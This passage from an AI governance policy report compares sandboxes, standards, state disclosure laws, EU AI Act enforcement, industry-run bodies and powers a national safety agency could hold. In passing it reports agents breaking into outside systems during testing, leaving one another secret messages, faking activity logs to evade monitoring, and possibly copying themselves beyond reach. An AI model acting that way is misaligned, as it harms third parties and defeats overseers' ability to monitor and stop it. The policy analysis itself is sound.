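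More than 50 countries have copied the British scheme. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined whether it helped participating firms by comparing those that had entered the sandbox with those that would enter later. Firms that had entered raised 15% (about $700,000) more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any money rose by half. In a separate comparison, 75% of sandbox firms were still in business, compared with 60% of similar firms that never took part.

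The FCA had accepted only 118 of 375 applicants by July 2019, and it may have chosen firms that would have done well anyway. Comparing accepted firms with later entrants removes part of this problem, but Cornelli and colleagues caution that entry was not random. The study is still fairly good evidence that a sandbox helps start-ups attract investors. It doesn't show whether customers were safer, and the researchers thought it was too early to measure consumer benefits.

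*AI Growth Lab* (2025), a proposal from the British technology ministry (DSIT) for a sandbox covering the whole economy, predicts that participants will receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without one. That is hard to reconcile with an increase of 15%. The ministry also reports that the FCA's scheme got products to market 40% faster. This speed is useful when products are safe, but releasing a dangerous model sooner would be harmful.

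### AI sandboxes in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up or join an AI sandbox. National authorities can't fine a participating company that follows their guidance in good faith, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. The EU has since postponed the deadline for having one by a year, to August 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

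Spain started its sandbox first, in 2025, with 12 systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a category that includes tools for hiring and lending. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) describes how Spanish officials used the experience to write guidelines for other companies. The sandbox was useful because it taught officials how their rules worked in practice. Marcelin also warns that companies might choose whichever country has the least strict sandbox.

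Britain launched an advisory version of its AI Growth Lab in June 2026, starting with legal services. Participants get help from several regulators at once, but their legal obligations stay the same, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The government also plans to use a Regulating for Growth Bill to seek the power to suspend laws temporarily for approved trials, according to its *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intends to put safety provisions among the "red lines" that no trial could cross.

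Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, matches companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms and doesn't depend on regulatory waivers. The tests mostly concern particular applications, such as a customer service chatbot, rather than whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

The boldest waiver proposal is the American SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could ask a federal agency to waive a regulation for up to two years and renew the waiver four times, for a total of ten years (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). If the agency refused, the White House science office could overrule it. The office couldn't waive state laws, acts of Congress or consumers' existing rights to sue.

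The SANDBOX Act was still a bill in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticised it as a route to broad deregulation. Senators have also considered including "AI Innovation Labs" for financial services in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill. In August, 78 organisations asked Senate leaders to remove the labs from the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

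Kraus's examples of rules that American businesses want relaxed include one requiring lenders to explain why they refused someone credit, which is difficult if an AI model made the decision. Relaxing such a rule could help or hurt borrowers, but it would make almost no difference to whether a frontier developer can control its agents.

### A triage tool and a model that finds software flaws

A sandbox is a good way to test a product if any harm stays among the participants, appears during the trial and stops when the trial ends. An AI tool that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first mostly meets these conditions. Suppose one hospital tries the tool on 2,000 patients over six months, with nurses checking every decision. If the tool wrongly marks 1% of patients as non-urgent, the nurses should see about 20 errors, usually within hours, and the hospital could return to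 its old system the same day. An error could still kill a patient, but it wouldn't endanger patients at other hospitals.

Even this trial could miss a rare fault. If the tool made a fatal error once in every 10,000 patients, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none during the trial (0.9999^2000). A national health service that then used the tool for 10 million patients annually could expect 1,000 such errors a year.

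If a regulator lets 50 companies try a frontier model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the harm might not stay inside the trial. A flaw in a popular program affects everyone who uses it, and a dishonest employee could use the model's attack code against a hospital that never agreed to take part. The model might also attack outsiders itself, as Mythos 5 did during UK AISI's July tests.

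Six months might also be too short for the harm to appear. Attackers try to avoid detection, and a spy agency might leave a valuable flaw unused for years. Even an obvious attack can take months to trace, as the one on RubyGems did. The regulator would also probably admit only reputable companies, whose good behaviour would be little evidence of what criminals might do with the same model.

Ending the trial would cut off access if the developer ran the model on its own servers, but participants who had downloaded the model could keep using it. In either case, the participants would still know about the flaws, and nobody could recover every copy of the attack code.

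*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measuring how much damage a model could do by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach (the share of other systems and users it could affect). A completely isolated model would score close to zero, but its reach could grow quickly once someone connected it to other systems. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for the reach of any highly capable model, so that it never counts as harmless just because it is in a sandbox.

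A limited release can still be useful. When OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, those organisations had a chance to find and repair flaws before everyone else got the model. But this protection came from restricting access. A waiver removes restrictions, so it can offer the same protection only if another law already prevents a general release.

### Testing in a secure government facility

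Supporters of sandboxes could reply that a frontier model should be tested in a secure government facility rather than in a trial with real customers. Testers would run it on isolated computers and deliberately try to make it cause harm. CAISI already does some testing in classified settings. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, included a federal testing role in her October 2026 principles for AI legislation.

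Secure testing is a much better idea than a waiver for dangerous models, because it can take place before any customer has the product. A waiver exposes customers to a product that the rules would otherwise keep from them. Testers can stage an attack instead of waiting for one, and they can end the test without leaving attack code in anyone else's hands. However, the test has to be properly isolated, and AISI's July tests were not, because the agents had internet access. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

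The quality of the test depends on how much the developer lets the testers see. Mehta suggests giving each hour of testing a weight of 1 if the testers have full access to the model's internals, but only 0.2 if they can use it only as a customer would. On this scale, 1,000 hours of testing with a customer's access count as 200 hours with full access. These weights are placeholders rather than measurements, but some such adjustment would stop a long, shallow test from looking thorough.

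A secure testing facility would help a government find out what a model can do and judge whether the risk is acceptable. But if testing remained voluntary, a developer could skip the test or ignore the result. To prevent this, the government would need the power to require the test and block the release of a model that failed, and whichever body held that power would effectively be a safety regulator.

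### What AI standards require

Standards can cover everything a developer does, including the internal use of models that a customer trial would miss. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four activities:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks.
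- **Map:** work out how people will use a system and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** deal with the most serious risks first.

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises companies to stop developing and using a system that poses a catastrophic risk until they can manage that risk. But the framework is voluntary, and companies decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 NIST added guidance on the risks of generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

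To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards, audit its own work and correct any problems. It can then pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a check every year.

These standards are general enough to apply to both a bank that uses a chatbot and a frontier developer. Newer guidance is more specific. In a 2024 draft on the misuse of powerful models, NIST advises developers to predict how criminals might use a model, protect its weights from theft and delay its release until the risk of misuse is acceptable. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar topics.

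### A good process doesn't prove that a model is safe

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks how a company manages risk, not whether the remaining risk is low. A developer could estimate that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, record the estimate, have the responsible executive accept the risk and release the model. It could keep its certificate if it had followed its own procedures.

An outcome standard limits the risk itself. For example, aviation regulators expect the designers of large airliners to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A designer can't meet this standard just by showing that it followed a particular process.

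Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, 21 months before METR criticised the company's evidence on misalignment. The auditor's finding doesn't conflict with METR's, because only METR was asking how dangerous the models were.

Process standards can make companies safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that certification to a widely used workplace safety standard reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. But unlike catastrophes, workplace injuries are common enough for managers to count them and see which precautions work.

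An outcome standard for frontier models would be hard to write. Suppose a standard allowed an AI agent to take one dangerous action per million tasks. To be 95% confident that the agent met it, testers would need to watch about three million tasks with no dangerous actions. A large developer could probably run that test. But if its agents then carried out a billion tasks, the standard would allow 1,000 dangerous actions. The result would also apply only to tasks like those in the test, and only if the agent behaved the same way when nobody was testing it.

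Standards bodies could make more progress by measuring individual safeguards. For example, UK AISI already records how long its experts take to jailbreak a model, so a standard could set a minimum number of hours. Developers might learn to pass the test without otherwise improving their safeguards much, so testers would have to keep changing their methods. Passing wouldn't show that a catastrophe was unlikely, but it would reveal more about a model than a certificate for good management does.

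### How long standards take

An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, because experts from many countries have to agree on the text. AI models mastered most of UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges in about a year, so a detailed standard could be out of date before anyone had to follow it.

In 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to write the technical details of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the lack of standards was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the rules. According to the European External Action Service (EEAS), the rules will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and from August 2028 for AI built into other products.

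National agencies can move faster. NIST published its generative AI guidance 18 months after the original framework, and Mehta treats this as a model for standards that change with the technology. Mehta proposes a review at least once a year, plus an emergency procedure for new dangers. These revisions would help with testing methods, but they can't provide a reliable test that scientists haven't invented.

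### How a voluntary standard gains force

Customers can make a standard compulsory in practice. If large banks and hospitals bought AI only from certified suppliers, a developer would have to get certified or lose those customers. But customers mainly care about risks to themselves. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model protects its data, and much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder to use for making a pathogen.

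Courts also give weight to standards in negligence suits, and legislators can refer to them in statutes. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. The EU goes further by requiring regulators to presume that a company following a European standard it has approved for high-risk systems complies with the matching parts of the AI Act.

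A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially follows NIST's generative AI guidance or a similar framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems. But a defence based on process can also protect a company when the result is unsafe, so it would be a poor choice for catastrophic harm.

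Legislatures can also turn a standard into a binding safety rule. After a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote boiler rules into law. A society of engineers published a national code in 1915, and other states gradually adopted it and had inspectors enforce it. An inspector could test a boiler by filling it with water at well above its normal pressure. Nobody has an equally reliable test for a frontier model. A law based on today's AI standards could require developers to manage risk carefully, but without such a test, someone would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

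## Could disclosure laws or an industry-run body take the place of a regulator?

A disclosure law leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, but requires it to publish its approach and report serious incidents. Under an industry-run body, developers would hand part of that decision to an organisation they jointly fund. Both can help outsiders find out what is happening inside AI companies, but neither can stop a dangerous model without government backing.

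### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
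| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
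| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general |

Disclosure laws are most useful for finding out what developers are doing. Under *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how it manages the risks of using a model internally. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives officials some information about models that no customer has seen. But the developer writes the summary and can propose a different schedule,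 and the law does not give the office a right to inspect the model.

The 10^26-operation threshold is a weakness in all three laws because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations, as it disclosed in December.

New York's main innovation is the office inside its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad power to write and enforce rules. The office could clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that the state could also share confidential reports with other states through a platform financial regulators already use.

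Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever it finds. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. But the auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework, so a developer that promised weak safeguards and delivered them could pass.

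California's whistleblower rules are quite strong for the people they cover. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But they protect only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

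### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

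Under the law, only deception can count as an incident before anyone is harmed, and deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. New York and Illinois use much the same definition.

A deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the law's exclusion for evaluations.

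That reading is open to question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to tempt its agents into deceiving the company, but the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could reply that none of this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Either way, a company that has just lost control of its agents shouldn't have to resolve a legal dispute before it knows whether to notify the government.

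Shorter reporting deadlines solve only part of the problem, because they run from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and told the Australian agency on 10 September. If the break-in had counted as a critical incident, Illinois's 72-hour rule would have required a report by about 15 August, and California's 15-day rule by 27 August. But neither rule would have made OpenAI search its records sooner, and the reports would have gone to American state officials.

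In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but they might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

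### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model with that rating going rogue, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence.

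The Midas Project made a clearer accusation in September. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, in which it promised to assign each model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed them under an older framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

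This accusation looks stronger because anyone can check whether the tiers are in OpenAI's safety reports. But only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 in court, and no company appears to have paid a penalty under it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied partly on older and broader laws. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. He sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public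 nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to add precautions when testing models, but he filed the suit four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. In August, before he sued, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that such tests were safe. They cited consumer-protection and privacy laws, but without a court order OpenAI was free to refuse.

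### How safe does a model have to be?

The main weakness of these laws is that they don't set a required level of safety. SB 53, for example, makes developers follow rules they choose themselves. According to a California Assembly legislative analysis (2025), the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

Holding developers to their own safety limits can penalize a company for setting a stricter one. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with more than a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another sets its limit at 1%. The first would break the law by releasing a model with a 0.02% risk, while the second could legally release one with a 1% risk, which is 50 times as high.

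Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises or to set limits they can easily meet. They can also change their promises, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are also small. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than an hour's revenue. A court could penalise several violations at once, but the total would probably still be much less than a large developer could gain by releasing a model early.

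Supporters argue that disclosure makes companies safer even if the law sets no standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with the missing risk tiers. A false statement about safety can also expose a company to a lawsuit, which gives executives a reason to check their claims.

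Evidence on disclosure from other industries is less encouraging than it first appeared. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the result didn't hold up, partly because a large salmonella outbreak just before the change had distorted the comparison. Frontier AI frameworks also lack the common scale that restaurant grades gave diners, so even an expert can struggle to tell which company is safer.

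Publicity also puts little pressure on companies when information stays confidential. California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records, and will publish only anonymised totals each year. There are good security reasons for this, but it means customers can't punish the company responsible for an incident.

The sponsors of the state laws seem to recognise the laws' limits. In September, the legislators who wrote the California and New York laws joined an Illinois colleague in asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

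### The European Union adds a supervisor

The EU AI Act also relies on developers to assess their own models, but it lets a public authority check their work and overrule them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also apply these rules to a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

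Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties only broadly, so independent experts drew up a more detailed code of practice with advice from companies and campaigners. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

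A signatory writes a safety framework, sets its own limits on acceptable risk and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The signatory must normally use outside evaluators, though CSIS notes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator. So far, the arrangement resembles SB 53.

The difference is what can happen next. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

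- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for a single violation. The AI Office can carry out all five functions, so it is a safety regulator for general-purpose models sold in Europe, even though much of the system looks like disclosure.

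The AI Office's powers were four months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to know how well it will use them. Enforcement may be so slow that a dangerous AI model is out of date before the European Commission fines its developer. The Commission opened its first formal case under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, against X in December 2023 and didn't fine the company until two years later.

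The Act's reporting rules also have gaps. The code sets the following deadlines for a first report:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These categories are broader than California's, but they mostly require harm that has already happened. An agent that broke into a system without doing serious damage might fall outside all of them, which may be why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems attack under the EU's rules. The Act also focuses on models that companies sell or supply in Europe, so it may not cover a research model that a developer uses only in its American offices.

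### How brokers regulate themselves

Some American companies and officials prefer an industry-run body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry funds and partly runs it. It writes rules, inspects firms, investigates complaints, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry.

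FINRA has this power because the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Courts have also limited how far a private body can act alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. A private AI body that tried to block a model would probably need similar government review.

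Self-regulation is also easier with thousands of members than with a few. If five frontier developers shared the costs equally, each would provide 20% of the budget, so the body might hesitate to punish any of them. The members would also be judging their closest competitors. A company that called for a rival's model to be delayed might be concerned about its dangers or trying to hold back a better product.

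### The proposals of mid-2026

Google proposed an industry-backed body for frontier AI on 25 June 2026. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes an independent, federally overseen organisation that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further by proposing that companies submit models to a new body up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The body would test the models for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process was shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

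That last step matters most because it would stop a reckless company from opting out. But a company could still release a model that failed a test unless the body, or an agency behind it, had the power to block the release.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing a proposal for a body modeled on FINRA, and that the White House was reviewing it. By early December, neither the administration nor Congress had created such a body. The administration adopted its unpublished testing framework in August and the voluntary accord in September. The accord borrowed the idea of companies setting standards together and hiring outside auditors, but left out the compulsory membership and government supervisor that make FINRA effective.

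### Why peer pressure worked in nuclear power

The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example, and one more relevant to catastrophic risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every reactor. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

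INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice and rates it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the other companies, so the head of a badly run plant faces embarrassment in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance costs. When something goes wrong at one plant, INPO shares the lessons with the others.

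Safety improved a great deal. A typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

Peer pressure through INPO helped to change the company that ran Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but only after a regulator had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that its reform plan was inadequate, and senior executives soon left.

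An AI body that had no law behind it would be weaker than either example:

| Function | FINRA, backed by the SEC | INPO, backed by the NRC | Voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Can demand members' records | Inspects every plant | Sees what members choose to show |
| Judging | Applies rules that the SEC has approved | Compares plants with the best in the industry | Applies standards that members agree on |
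| Requiring | Can fine and suspend members | Uses peer pressure and insurance costs | Uses peer pressure |
| Stopping | Can ban brokers, subject to SEC review | Relies on the NRC | None |
| Learning | Collects complaints and disciplinary records | Shares lessons from mishaps with every operator | Shares what members report |

Like nuclear operators, AI companies could all face strict rules after a disaster at one of them. But when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could teach a neighbouring company how to run its reactors better without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and some of their safety knowledge may also help a rival build a stronger model. They could still share information about incidents, which would reveal fewer secrets than opening their laboratories to competitors.

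### What an AI version would need

A Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that a body inspired by FINRA could work, but that its designers would have to solve several problems. The first is how to fund it without creating conflicts of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose investments they rated, and gave many risky investments excellent ratings. The paper therefore proposes separating the jobs of defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and testing the models. Under this proposal, AI companies could pay for shared equipment, but none of their money should go to the people who write the standards.

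The body would also need guaranteed access to models. Companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The body would need strong security too, because its early access to every leading American model and its detailed evidence of what each could do would make it one of the best targets for foreign spies.

An industry-run body would need to improve its tests as models changed, since a certificate might be little evidence about a model that its developer updated a month later. The authors also expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

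Guaranteed access would require a law, and money from outside the industry would probably have to come from Congress. An industry-run body that met these conditions would therefore face much of the same political opposition as a government regulator. It could still hire more easily than a federal agency, because it could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. Congress could use that advantage by letting the body run the tests while a government agency kept the power to demand access and block a release.

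## What would a national AI safety agency add?

A national AI safety agency could examine a frontier model, require changes to it or stop it, all without the developer's consent. Its value would depend on which of those powers it had and whether it could use them well. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a regulator inside the Commerce Department, but none had become law.

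### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Functions it supplies | What light-touch governance has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled access and information | Finding out, learning | Testing agreements and voluntary reports |
| Binding standards | Judging, requiring | Safety frameworks that developers write themselves |
| Inspection inside companies | Finding out | Evaluators whom a company invites |
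| Oversight of internal deployment | Finding out, judging and requiring, before release | Controls that the developer designs and checks |
| Emergency stop orders | Stopping | Persuasion, or powers made for other purposes |
| Licensing | Judging, requiring, stopping | The developer decides when to release |
| Limits on the pace of development | Requiring, stopping | A company's own decision to pause |

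**Compelled access** matters most when a company would rather keep quiet. After the RubyGems attack, an agency could have required every large developer to search its logs for the packages. But the agency would first have had to suspect that an AI developer was involved, so it would also need regular reports that don't depend on officials asking the right question. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days.

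**Binding standards** would fix a flaw in disclosure laws, which can penalise a developer for promising more than its rivals do. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It could replace outdated technical rules, but no new edition of the standards could give the public a smaller safety margin than the last. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises. But nobody can yet measure that margin well, so the regulator might struggle to show that dropping a useless rule is safe.

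**Inspection** catches problems that testing a model can miss. ARI points out that a test can reveal a dangerous ability the developer did nothing about, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the test. It proposes a permanent team for examining developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. METR's staff already do something similar at Anthropic, but by invitation, and the least cautious developer is the least likely to invite them. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors.

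**Oversight of internal deployment** would move these checks earlier, to the stage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The start of that stage is hard to define because engineers may try dozens of unfinished versions of a model during training. Testing every version would badly slow research, and testing only the last might be too late. A regulator could instead require a test before a model first got internet access or began writing code for its successor, since its mistakes could then start to affect people outside the company or the next model.

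**An emergency order** covers dangers that the standards failed to anticipate. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The technical requirement matters as much as the legal power, because a developer can't obey a shutdown order if the agent has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't know about.

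Under ARI's proposal, a few senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had until the evening of 15 June to ask a court to extend its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. It kept the controls in place until 30 June and never published its evidence.

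**Licensing** requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, so the release has to wait if the evidence is unclear. Under a stop-order system the release would go ahead, because the government can block it only by showing that the model is dangerous. Unclear results are common for today's frontier models. After METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, for example, a government relying on stop orders would probably have let the company's models go ahead, while a strict licensing authority might not have.

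In 2023, a framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed that companies building models like GPT-4 register with an independent body, which could make testing and incident reporting conditions of a licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a later bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and bar developers from putting them on the market until they met the bill's safety criteria.

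**Limits on pace** go furthest, because they could restrain a developer whose current model had passed every test. The argument for them is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that safety work and government oversight can't keep up. A regulator could cap how fast a company's models improve, limit the computing power it uses, or require people to stay in charge of its research. Each rule would need a reliable measure of capability or automation, and developers would have a strong incentive to evade the rules.

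A September bill from Sanders would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### The proposals before Congress

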